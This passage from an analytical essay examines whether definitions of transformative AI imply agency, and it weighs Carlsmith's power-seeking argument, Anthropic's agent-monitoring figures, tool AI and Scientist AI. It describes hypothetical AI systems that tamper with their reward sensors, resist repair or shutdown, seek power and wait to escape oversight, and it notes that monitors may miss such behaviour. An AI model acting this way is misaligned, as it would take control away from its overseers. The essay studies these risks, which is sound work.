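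An AI most clearly needs resources when it carries out experiments. A computational experiment requires little more than a computer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which an AI must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test 15 months later. Physical experiments are harder to hand over to an AI. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers use AI a lot but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

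Choosing the next question is the part of research closest to agency, since a good choice may depend on where a line of work could lead in ten years. Anthropic tested a short-range version of this skill by comparing its AI model, Claude, with the human researcher at difficult moments taken from real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. Recommending the next step in a session requires some judgement about research, but a system can do it without having its own research programme or the power to fund one.

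An AI that automates research needs to know more about itself when the research is about AI. A system that helps to design its successor has to know how developers train, test and shut down AI models, whereas a system looking for a malaria drug doesn't need to know what a data centre is. Karnofsky's feedback loop depends on AI research, so the AI that drives it would probably know much of what strategic awareness requires. But it might never use that knowledge to plan on its own behalf.

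The AI's role also depends on who joins the steps of the research. People can do the long-range planning and keep the authority to spend money if they pass the results from each program to the next. But a single AI that carries a project from the first paper to the last experiment over several years has to do much of that planning itself.

### Two laboratories with the same output

Imagine two laboratories that each discover 50 useful drugs a year.

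The staffed laboratory uses several hundred specialised programs. One reads papers, another proposes compounds and another controls the robots that mix them. A scheduling program could assign all the work, but the human director treats its output as advice. She chooses the projects and signs for every large purchase. (Eric Drexler's proposal for AI services has a similar structure.)

At the autonomous laboratory, a single AI system controls the budget. It sets a five-year research plan, rents computers, hires contractors and changes the plan when results are disappointing. Its owners receive the drugs and an annual report.

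Both laboratories have PASTA. The staffed one qualifies because the definition concerns what the AI systems *can* automate, and they could do the director's job if she let them. If they couldn't, her laboratory would not have PASTA even with the same 50 drugs, though it might still be transformative by a growth-rate definition.

The autonomous system is a planner in Carlsmith's sense if its plans promote an objective of its own, and since it manages its own computers and money, it can probably predict how losing them would affect the plan. In the staffed laboratory, the only long-range plan may be the director's. If the compound-proposing program behaves strangely, she can stop using it and lose a few weeks. The owners of the autonomous laboratory might not recognise strange behaviour, because they don't know what the projects are for. They could close the system's bank account if they saw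 a reason to, but that would stop it only if it hadn't found other sources of money.

The autonomous system might pursue only what its owners want and stop as soon as they ask, while the director of the staffed laboratory could order a poison. To judge whether either is dangerous, an inspector would need to examine the AI's objectives in one building and the director's in the other. The inspector couldn't tell which building was which from the number of drugs or the word "PASTA".

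Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, argue for something between these laboratories. They want developers to train AI specifically to do AI research with people, from the first idea to the experiments, so that both improve. They expect this to be faster and safer than aiming for AI that improves itself alone. Such a partnership could drive much of Karnofsky's loop without being PASTA, because the AI might never be able to do the human partners' share. The extra safety would come from keeping people involved, which is a choice about how to organise research. A definition based on research output alone wouldn't include that choice.

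### AI-led research by late 2026

By autumn 2026, AI companies were publishing figures on how much AI contributes to AI research, the part of science that matters most to the feedback loop. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, separates how much of the research AI does from how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power.

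The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, describes how Anthropic measured AI's share of its research. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated it on a scale from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without human intervention. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise.

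On this scale, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or above, and none was fully autonomous. The rise is too large for modest rating errors to explain, though the ratings came from a model in the same family, which is not ideal. The 26% share doesn't show how much faster research went, because the tasks that people still lead can delay the rest.

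The "Led" rating describes how much of a task people leave to Claude, which is close to agency, but it doesn't show whether Claude has any objective beyond the task. Anthropic's separate figures on oversight provide evidence about control. A monitoring system checks what agents are about to do and can block it. In August it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions, or over 20,000. Other monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people review the 50 or so with the highest priority. The low blocking rate could mean that agents rarely attempt anything dangerous, or that the monitoring misses a lot.

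Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR tried to measure the speed of progress at Anthropic. Its staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

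METR's tentative guess is that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train the models, does not explain it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. He uses a model in which

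software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

If a company doubles both its research labour and its computing power, progress doubles, but doubling labour alone would make progress only 1.46 times faster. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more computing power, and that counting this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. If he is right, governments could slow AI research by restricting that computing power, so people would keep an important means of control even if AI did most of the labour.

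Outsiders can't settle the dispute with the public data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The public estimate also applies mainly to well-specified tasks, and choosing which questions are worth asking is rarely a well-specified task.

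Mowshowitz (2026) draws a much darker conclusion in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI) less than a year away, and that if it came that quickly it would probably kill everyone. METR's estimate is relevant to how soon RSI might arrive, but the claim that it would probably kill everyone needs further assumptions about what the AI would aim at and whether people could stop it.

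METR assesses speed and danger separately. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026). It also found that AI was automating some components of the work while people remained involved. Automating one component need not make the whole process much faster. If coding takes 20 days of a 100-day project and AI makes it ten times faster, the project still takes 82 days.

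A month later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with the October report, but part of the conflict may come from different uses of the term. The News International defines it as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors. Anthropic, as IT之家 reports, uses it for AI that develops its successor entirely on its own. The staffed laboratory could meet the first definition while its director made every important decision.

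More data on output would not show whether a company's AI agents have goals of their own. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures inputs, process and outputs, including AI agent use, how researchers spend their time, lines of code and numbers of experiments. An agent that wanted nothing beyond its assigned task could produce the same figures as one that was waiting for a chance to escape. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* therefore proposes that companies also track whether oversight keeps pace with research, and count the incidents in which AI systems subvert it. Access to these figures would depend on companies' willingness to publish them. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that nearly all the evidence on automated AI research comes from patchy, voluntary releases. Even a complete count of incidents would miss an AI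 that had its own objectives but had not yet acted on them.

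## Which catastrophe arguments need the missing properties

Karnofsky defined transformative AI in one 2016 post and discussed its dangers in another. The second post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, sorts them into misuse, accidents and other risks. Misuse means that someone who wants power, such as a dictator or a terrorist group, gets hold of an enormously powerful technology that AI has made possible. In an accident, the AI itself does something that nobody wanted. The other risks, chiefly lost jobs and greater inequality, come from the widespread use of AI. Karnofsky expected these to develop gradually, giving people time to respond, and thought them less likely to become a global catastrophe.

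He also conceded that a globally catastrophic accident "only makes sense for certain kinds of AI". His account of accidents concerns goal-directed systems, such as those that learn by trial and error to maximise a reward. So the person who introduced the term "transformative AI" did not think that every transformative AI could cause such an accident.

### Catastrophes that people choose

A program that designs viruses could take a list of properties, return a design, and do nothing more until the next request. A terrorist group that wanted to kill most of humanity might find this program very useful. The group would supply the goal and make all the plans, including how to hide from the police. The argument that misuse of AI could be catastrophic therefore works even if the AI has no goals, as long as it is capable enough and the wrong people can use it.

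Misuse requires somebody to control the AI. If it ignored its instructions or pursued its own goals, terrorists would have a much less reliable weapon. Making AI more obedient reduces the risk of accidents but doesn't prevent misuse, and may even make it easier.

Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* defines misuse as catastrophe that results from human decisions and not from autonomous AI. Examples include an extinction-level war fought with AI that does exactly what each side tells it, and "tool AI" that makes a totalitarian government permanent. Martin rates war as the biggest of these threats, though the ratings are based on intuition and meant only to guide further research.

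A 2019 survey that Martin draws on asked researchers how likely they thought various AI disasters were. Based on the median estimates, about 40% of the probability went to war, misuse and "other", the answers that did not centre on AI taking over. The researchers' median confidence in their answers was only 2 out of 7, but the answers suggest that much expert worry about AI does not depend on AI having dangerous goals.

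Misuse and accident can be hard to separate. In one of Martin's scenarios, hackers backed by a rogue state release an adaptive computer virus against another country's financial system. It spreads through AI services around the world, and tens of millions of people lose access to their money. The hackers started the attack deliberately but could not have stopped it. In another scenario, automated military systems miscalculate and set off a war that no government intended.

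A catastrophic accident doesn't always require an AI with goals. Software that misread a radar signal could start a nuclear war if generals had connected it to the missiles. Carlsmith argues that an AI that doesn't seek power is easier to contain, because the harm it can do is limited by the power it already has. That limit is much less reassuring for a program that can launch missiles than for a faulty accounting program. Karnofsky's concession is best read as a claim about the kind of accident he described, in which an AI competently pursues the wrong goal.

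### An accident step by step

Karnofsky illustrates that kind of accident with a DeepMind program that learnt to play Atari video games. The program chose its moves to maximise a reward, the game score. Suppose a far more capable system learns in the same way but can also act outside the game. It could tamper with the sensor that reports its reward, so that the sensor always showed the highest possible value. Then it could try to stop anyone from repairing the sensor or turning the system off. Karnofsky calls this a formally correct solution to the problem, though probably not the one the programmers wanted.

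A system would have to plan and understand its own situation to tamper with its reward sensor, just as it would to resist shutdown. It would also have to choose its actions for the sake of future reward. A program that could explain reward sensors perfectly to a student, but did not act to obtain reward, would not tamper with its own sensor.

Karnofsky thought engineers might miss the problem because such behaviour might appear only in a sophisticated system, or in a complicated situation that no test had covered. Unwanted behaviour can also look much like clever behaviour. Still, his rough impression in 2016 was that the overall likelihood of such an accident was not high, because he expected people to take precautions.

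### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith states the accident argument explicitly enough that readers can check each step. His 2021 version has six premises about the years up to 2070, and he gives each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true. The argument concerns APS systems, which have advanced capabilities, plan in pursuit of objectives and understand what gaining power would achieve.

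| Premise | Probability | What it adds to the argument |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% | Capability, planning and strategic awareness |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | A reason to build this kind of AI and not another |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | Problems with the AI's objectives |
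| 4. Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | Power-seeking |
| 5. This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. | 40% | The failure of human control |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, which destroys humanity's long-term potential. | 95% | A judgement about what people would lose |

The six probabilities multiply to about 5%. None of the premises mentions transformative AI.

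"Incentives" in premise 2 has a broad meaning. If people want tables, and the only tables that anyone can make efficiently are flammable, then Carlsmith would say there is an incentive to make flammable tables. Companies could likewise have an incentive to build APS systems even if their customers would prefer something else. (His reasons for expecting this concern both the usefulness of planning and the methods available for building AI.)

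Premise 3 is about what a system would do in the situations it actually meets. Carlsmith expects it to be very difficult to build an AI that would not seek power in any circumstances. But engineers might make a system with flawed objectives safe in practice by watching it closely or limiting what it can do. He also doubts that dangerous systems would often look attractive enough to deploy, because ordinary testing should reveal many of their problems unless the AI deceives the testers.

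Carlsmith's later premises allow for people to notice failures and respond. He expects smaller failures to give warning before any failure causes a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He thinks a world that had suffered that much damage would be in a dire position, but he doesn't consider the loss of all human power inevitable.

### What counts as an APS system

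Carlsmith counts an AI as having advanced capabilities if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military and political strategy, hacking and persuasion. The AI can consist of many smaller systems, and it needn't match people at everything. He deliberately chose a low threshold, so some APS systems would be too weak to threaten humanity, even collectively.

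Carlsmith's standard for planning is undemanding too. A system meets it if we can predict what the system does by supposing that it models the consequences of its actions and picks those that serve its objectives. The objectives don't have to be simple, constant or long-term. A system that plans only when somebody gives it a task can qualify even if it has no aims between tasks. It doesn't have to modify itself or learn after its release, and parts that can't plan separately might form a planner together. Carlsmith counts MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns how a game works and uses that knowledge to plan its moves. As far as he understood them, various self-driving cars also qualified.

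A company therefore can't show that its AI isn't a planner just by pointing out that the AI waits for instructions or consists of many programs. But a planner isn't necessarily dangerous. Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars, like AlphaGo, lack strategic awareness. An AI with strategic awareness might still have objectives that end with the day's work, and he lists limited time horizons among the reasons premise 4 might be false.

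Outsiders can't always tell whether a system plans. The program AlphaStar carries out complex strategies over long periods in the video game StarCraft. Carlsmith was unsure whether it chooses its moves by considering their distant consequences or does something quite different that looks similar from outside. He is clearer about organisations, and counts a group made up largely of people as human even if it behaves like an agent. So the staffed laboratory in the PASTA example, whose human director makes the long-range plans, would not count as an AI planner just because it contained hundreds of AI programs.

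Other versions of the argument set different requirements. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) lists high capability, goal-directedness and situational awareness as separate preconditions. Goal-directedness here means pursuing goals consistently over long periods, which is more than Carlsmith requires of a planner. Situational awareness means knowing that one is an AI and whether one is in training or in use. A system that knew engineers were training it, but had little idea what it could do with more money or computing power, would meet Hadshar's awareness condition but not Carlsmith's.

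The preconditions also need separate evidence. One of the six AI researchers Hadshar interviewed thought the systems of 2023 were not goal-directed enough for real power-seeking. The researcher expected more capable systems to be at least somewhat more goal-directed, but was unsure how much more. All six worked on existential risk and none was a sceptic, so this doubt came from someone inclined to take the danger seriously.

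### Disempowerment as a transformation

In a footnote on the 2016 definition, Carlsmith says that such a transformation would be "the result, not the cause." Knowing that AI will be transformative can still change how likely a takeover seems, even though it doesn't explain why one would happen.

Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures. Transformative AI arrives in 60 of them, and in 6 of those it disempowers humanity. A forecaster would start by putting the chance of disempowerment at 6%. If she learns that transformative AI will arrive, she can discard the other 40 futures, which raises the chance to 6 in 60, or 10%. This increase is legitimate, but it comes entirely from ruling out futures in which AI has no transformative effect. She still doesn't know what distinguishes the 6 bad futures from the other 54. To find out, she would need to know something about the AI before it took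 power, such as whether it could plan and what its objectives were.

The same footnote contains the converse point, that disempowerment does not require any particular rate of economic growth. As Yudkowsky's scenario showed, a growth threshold could miss a catastrophe. A system that was excellent at hacking, persuasion and military strategy but no use in a factory or laboratory might also seize power without meeting Cotra's test. Karnofsky's rough definition would include this system only after it had brought about a transition, too late for a warning.

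Carlsmith acknowledges that the economic value of such AI progress is debatable. An AI that could outwit governments would probably be worth a great deal to businesses, and the methods used to build it would probably produce other useful systems. In practice, dangerous AI and rapid growth may often arrive together. The footnote shows only that neither definition guarantees that they will.

### The definitions compared

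The table compares the main definitions with the five properties that catastrophe arguments use. "Partly" means that an AI would need some of the property to do the work that the definition describes. The table includes the APS system for comparison.

| Definition | Planning | Strategic awareness | Content of goals | Power-seeking | Human ability to correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
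| Karnofsky: transition as large as the industrial revolution | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Karnofsky: all the functions of human scientists | Partly | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Karnofsky: most jobs or wages | Partly | Partly, if the jobs include running organisations | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
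| Karnofsky: AI-centred technology | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone: radical change | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified, though society cannot in practice reverse the change |
| Cotra: tenfold acceleration of growth | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
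| Trammell and Korinek: capital replaces labour | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified, though the models assume that investors direct the machines |
| Karnofsky: PASTA | Partly | Partly, if the research is about AI | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Carlsmith: APS system | Required | Required | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

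Only the definitions that describe work come close to specifying agency. No definition in the table, including that of the APS system, specifies what the AI aims at. An APS system could in principle have excellent objectives and accept correction from anyone entitled to give it. Carlsmith's definition includes planning and strategic awareness, and he argues for the other properties in premises 3 to 5. Someone who starts from a definition of transformative AI has to argue for all five properties.

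### How much the unstated premise carries

Premises 3 to 6 give a rough idea of how much depends on the step from "transformative" to "APS". In 2021 Carlsmith put them at 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 9.9%. This is his chance of catastrophe by 2070 if APS systems are possible and people have strong incentives to build them. Let *s* be the chance that transformative AI takes this form. If other forms carried no risk of an AI takeover, then

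P(takeover given transformative AI) = *s* × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ *s* × 0.099.

The first results column below uses these numbers. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate from about 5% to over 10%. If the whole increase came from premises 3 to 6, their probabilities would have to multiply to over 19%. The last column shows the results in that case.

| Chance that transformative AI takes APS form | Risk with the 2021 numbers | Risk if premises 3 to 6 come to 19% |
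| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 8.9% | 17% |
| 50% | 4.9% | 10% |
| 20% | 2.0% | 4% |

The risk in the top row is more than four times that in the bottom row, and the two rows differ only in a premise not stated in the phrase "transformative AI". None of these figures is a forecast for today.

The probabilities being multiplied are uncertain. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his premises, his overall estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central figure moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. He warns that people may hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so an argument can look weaker because someone has divided it into more steps. Adding *s* as a seventh step risks the same mistake. The conclusion could also be true when a premise is false, for instance if an AI that didn't quite meet the APS definition sought power anyway.

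It's easy to set *s* too low by mistaking it for the share of AI systems that plan and understand power. Carlsmith expects APS systems to exist alongside many other kinds, and a few could be enough to cause a disaster. Suppose that ten companies each have an independent 20% chance of building such a system. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. Believing that most transformative AI will consist of harmless tools is therefore not yet a reason to use the bottom row of the table. However, the harmless tools might help people detect and contain the dangerous systems, which would lower the probabilities of premises 4 and 5.

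### From agency to power-seeking

The value of *s* concerns whether transformative AI would be an agent that understands its situation, not whether such an agent would seek power. An argument can fail at either step. If such agents tend to seek power but transformative work doesn't require them, people could get the benefits by building something else, though they would still have to worry about a single developer building an agent anyway. If transformative AI has to be such an agent but these agents rarely seek power, avoiding them would give up the benefits for little extra safety, and misuse might deserve more attention.

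Arguments that agency leads to power-seeking usually rely on the Instrumental Convergence Thesis, the claim that some subgoals help with many different final goals, as money would help the theorem-proving AI. Bales and colleagues point out that even if this is true of goals in general, it might not be true of the goals that future AI systems have. An AI that only wants to finish a crossword in the next minute would gain little from a second data centre, while one that wants to cure every disease might gain a lot.

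The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has examined the proposed subgoals individually and found the case for some much stronger than for others. But according to Bales and colleagues, his negative results assume that an AI's desires are a random sample of all possible desires. Developers will probably train AI for jobs that people care about, and money, influence and computing power help with many of those jobs. So real goals may favour power-seeking more than random ones would, though developers may also have more control over them than the assumption of randomness suggests.

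The thesis is also unnecessary if humans deliberately give an AI power-seeking goals, a possibility Bales and colleagues mention. If a dictator told an AI agent to take control of a neighbouring country, the agent would seek power because he had asked it to. That would be misuse, and the AI would not be misaligned with its user, at least at first. He could call the agent off later only if it still accepted his instructions, and his original order doesn't guarantee that.

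### Forecasts that begin with an economic milestone

Some forecasts include the bridging premise in a single number. In 2022 the Future Fund, a short-lived philanthropic organisation, described a world in which some computer program could do any human job for $25 an hour or less, though not necessarily the same program for every job. The fund would count AGI as developed once AI systems powered a transformation as profound as that one, so its definition of AGI is based on impact.

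The Future Fund then gave a 15% chance that humanity would go extinct or drastically curtail its future potential "due to loss of control of AGI", if AGI arrived by 2070. It offered $500,000 for a published analysis that moved this figure down to 7% or up to 35%. The condition in the forecast is about labour and the economy, so to estimate the risk from loss of control, a forecaster has to decide how likely such an economy is to contain AI that people could lose control of.

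Open Philanthropy later ran a similar contest with $225,000 in prizes. It defined AGI roughly as AI that developers could quickly and affordably train to do nearly all "economically and strategically valuable tasks" at human cost or less. Including strategically valuable tasks brings the definition closer to Carlsmith's advanced capabilities, because those tasks could help an AI gain power. But the definition still describes what AI can learn to do. Entrants had to work out whether the AI would have objectives that gave it a reason to escape control.

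Two forecasters could both accept the Future Fund's 15% for different reasons. One might be certain that the AI would take APS form and put the chance of catastrophe from APS systems at 15%. The other might think APS form only 30% likely but put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it does take that form. Suppose that new research convinces both that the chance of APS form is 45%, and that both still ignore risks from other forms. The first forecaster's estimate falls to just under 7%, low enough to meet the fund's lower threshold, while the second's rises to 22.5%.

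## Whether transformative impact requires AI agents

The chance that transformative AI takes APS form (AI that plans in pursuit of objectives and understands what power would let it achieve) depends largely on whether other kinds of AI could do the same work. People who expect agents may be making one of three claims: that enough capable agents would be *sufficient* to bring about a transformation, that agents would be the *cheapest* way to do so, or that agents would be *necessary* because nothing else would work.

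The difference matters to a government considering a ban on AI agents. If agents are necessary, the ban would also prevent the transformation, including any cures or cheap energy it might have brought. If agents are only the cheapest way to bring about the transformation, people could still have the benefits at a higher price or after a longer wait, though companies would have a reason to evade the ban. If agents are sufficient but something else is just as cheap, people would lose little from the ban.

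### Reasons to expect agents

Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect AI agents: they are useful, the available methods may favour them, and they may arise as by-products. He puts the most weight on usefulness. He also gives reasons why agents might not be needed or built. Translating a text or classifying a protein does not seem to require planning, and specialised systems may need less planning than general ones. Developers might also avoid agents because they are dangerous, or because an AI that plans might deserve moral concern.

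Planning lets a system bring about a particular result in an unfamiliar situation where mistakes have serious consequences. A health ministry that wants to eliminate malaria on an island can't try a thousand campaigns and keep the best. It has to predict how mosquitoes, clinics and villagers would respond to each option and choose on that basis. Carlsmith thinks that selling products, running experiments and pursuing military aims all have this structure. Strategic awareness helps too, since a plan for the island that ignored who could cancel the budget would be a poor one. Even a system that only answers questions might do better if it planned which data to examine and which lines of reasoning to follow.

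Available training methods could produce systems that plan, even for work that doesn't require planning. The most efficient way to automate thousands of tasks might be to train one system that learns new tasks from very little data, and the best way to train it might be to have agents compete in simulated environments. Training on internet text also makes it hard to prevent a system from learning about its own situation.

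Planning might also arise as a by-product. A system trained only to predict text might begin to plan internally because planning improved its predictions, and its developers might not be able to tell. But the more useful planning is, the more likely this becomes, so the by-product argument partly depends on the argument from usefulness. Carlsmith writes that he would take substantial comfort from learning that agents were not uniquely useful for the work people want done.

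He cautions against the common inference that AI will need the same ability humans use for a task, because he thinks such predictions have a poor record. The self-driving cars of 2021 had little broad understanding of their surroundings, though one might have expected them to need it. Nobody could be sure that the language models writing code in 2021 planned anything, even though writing complex code might have seemed to require high-level planning.

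Coding has since become a weaker example, because companies now hand long software projects to AI agents. A model may write a short program by piecing together familiar patterns, but a project that lasts several days will run into bugs nobody predicted, and something must then decide what to do next. The caution therefore seems better justified for short tasks than for long ones.

### A planner built from parts that don't plan

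Carlsmith imagines a company using several programs to automate its chief executive's long-term planning. One generates plans, another predicts how each plan would affect long-term earnings, and a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider the plan legal and ethical. A fourth breaks the plan into tasks for other systems.

To see how they would work together, suppose the company discards any plan with less than, say, an 80% chance of approval and then takes the most profitable one left.

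| Plan | Predicted earnings | Predicted chance of approval | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buy up competitors and raise prices | $800 million | 30% | Discarded |
| Open a factory abroad | $600 million | 90% | Chosen |
| Improve the existing product | $500 million | 95% | Not chosen |

Together, these programs compare the consequences of several actions and pick the one that best serves an objective, even if no single program is trying to raise earnings lawfully. The earnings program, for instance, only forecasts profits or losses. But if a flood cut the factory's predicted earnings to $400 million, the system as a whole would switch to improving the product. The easiest way to predict its behaviour is to treat it as a planner that wants the highest earnings the judges would accept.

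This arrangement has advantages over a single opaque planner. Engineers can read the objective in the selection rule, test the approval program separately, or raise the 80% threshold. People can also do some of the steps. If a human director chose among the plans, part of the planning would be human, which Carlsmith thinks could be a useful check. The check would fail if the director had to approve 400 plans a day and stopped reading them. He also expects pressure to remove people from the process as AI gets faster and waiting for them slows the work.

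### Tool AI

Four years before he defined transformative AI, Karnofsky argued against assuming that advanced AI would be an agent. The Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the risks of advanced AI, expected such AI to pursue a goal as effectively as possible, so it wanted to make sure the goal was safe. Karnofsky (2012) objected in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that the charity had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

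His example of a tool was Google Maps. It scores several routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. The driver can take that route, ask for another or stay at home. Google Maps has no goal of getting her to go anywhere, so tricking her would serve no purpose.

Karnofsky distinguished tools from agents by their instructions. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a set of data. A tool then reports the action to the user, together with its likely consequences and the alternatives, while an agent carries the action out. If programmers can separate the calculation from the last step, they can write a reporting step instead of an execution step. He thought this was possible for nearly all existing software and probably for very intelligent software too, though he wasn't highly confident.

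He considered several objections. Some people thought a self-improving AI would inevitably become an agent, but he suggested running a tool through a fixed number of improvements to get a better tool. Others worried that a tool would have to act to collect data. He replied that it could work with the data it had and report what else would be worth collecting. Another objection was that people racing for power would build agents anyway. He answered that such people would probably ignore theories of safe goals too, so the remedy was security measures to stop them.

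Karnofsky's distinction is clearest when the calculation is easy. A program can compare all the sensible routes across a city, but one looking for a cure for cancer can't score every possible research project. It has to decide which projects to investigate and when to give up on them, so it may have to plan before it reports anything. Gwern Branwen (2016), in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, warns that such internal planning could become dangerous. He also doubts that human approval would catch every bad suggestion, because the tool's summary might leave out a drawback that mattered to the user, and users tend to check less as they come to trust a tool.

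Most software also acts without waiting for approval. A car's stability control brakes a skidding wheel on its own because the driver would react too slowly to help. Route planning is a convenient example of software that does wait, because the driver has plenty of time to decide.

### AI as a set of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) explains how AI could transform research without a single powerful agent. He describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services, such as translation, engineering design and software testing. These services include developing new ones, so the collection can become comprehensive even if no individual system can do everything.

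Suppose that advances in AI make it possible to speed up and automate every human task, including the parts of AI research that people still do. The resulting improvements lead to further improvements, as in Karnofsky's feedback loop, but the research process as a whole produces them, so no system has to rewrite itself. AI agents are only one kind of product that this process can supply.

Translation illustrates how a very knowledgeable system could have a narrow job. A superhuman translator might benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but its task would still be to turn one text into another. Drexler argues that training it for both quality and efficiency would discourage it from spending computing power on anything else, including thinking about world domination.

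He also answers the worry that human supervision would be too slow. Basic AI research produces algorithms and training methods, which need not affect the outside world until somebody uses them. People could monitor this research without approving every step, and supervise the applications more closely. They could also have independent systems produce competing designs and other systems check them for faults.

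Drexler's services include stable agents for particular tasks, but he sees no need for a self-modifying agent that combines all these abilities and pursues its own goals in the world. Carlsmith's threshold for an APS system is much lower. An AI that ran a two-year drug project on a fixed budget could be both one of Drexler's services and an APS system. So even if Drexler is right that an open-ended agent would add little value, Carlsmith may be right that the economy would contain many systems of the kind he worries about.

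Drexler concedes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. Such services would make dangerous agents easier to build, and he expects somebody to build them unless others actively prevent it. He hopes that by then people will have very capable AI services to help them defend themselves.

A survey of AI researchers somewhat supports the idea that many narrow systems could together be transformative. In *Forecasting Transformative AI: An Expert Survey*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) surveyed attendees of three AI conferences in 2018. Their definition of transformative AI was AI that replaces people in at least half of economically useful work, and it explicitly allowed for Drexler's model. The median respondent gave even odds that narrow systems could collectively do 90% of paid human tasks within 25 years, compared with 32.5 years for a single broad system.

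However, the survey was about breadth, and a narrow system such as AlphaZero can still plan. A language model can be very broad even if it only answers questions. Language models have made a single broad system look much easier to build than it did in 2018. This weakens Drexler's case for specialised components, but it doesn't show that the broad system must be an agent.

### Scientist AI

Drexler relies on limited tasks to keep an AI's goals limited. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues want an AI that has no goals about the world. Their 2025 paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for the available data, and another would use the theories to answer questions. Both would track their uncertainty.

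Suppose someone asks whether a new drug is dangerous. Instead of relying on whichever theory seems most likely, the system would average over the theories:

P(harm given the data) = sum over theories of P(theory given the data) × P(harm given the theory).

If one theory is 70% likely and implies a 1% risk of harm from a drug, while another is 30% likely and implies a 40% risk, the overall risk is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 12.7%. A system that considered only the more likely theory would report 1%. People could use the same calculation to supervise an agent. If they blocked any action with more than a 5% risk of serious harm, they would block this drug based on the averaged estimate but allow it based on the single-theory estimate.

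Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop this idea (Booth, 2025, *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*). Its researchers want to separate understanding from preference, and think an AI could understand the world to any depth without having to prefer one outcome to another. LawZero hopes to use such AI to speed up scientific discovery and oversee agents. In July, it announced a mathematical safety case for an AI that makes honest predictions without pursuing goals of its own (LawZero, 2026, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*). The safety case supports the claim that a predictor could be safe if a real system satisfies the mathematical assumptions, but it doesn't test whether the predictor could match agents at research.

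A predictor without goals could also become part of an agent. A short program could query it for the action most likely to double a company's profits, carry out that action, and repeat. Like the automated chief executive, the combined system would plan, even though the predictor did not have profit as a goal. LawZero's approach could therefore remove hidden goals from the predictor without preventing users from adding explicit ones through such a program.

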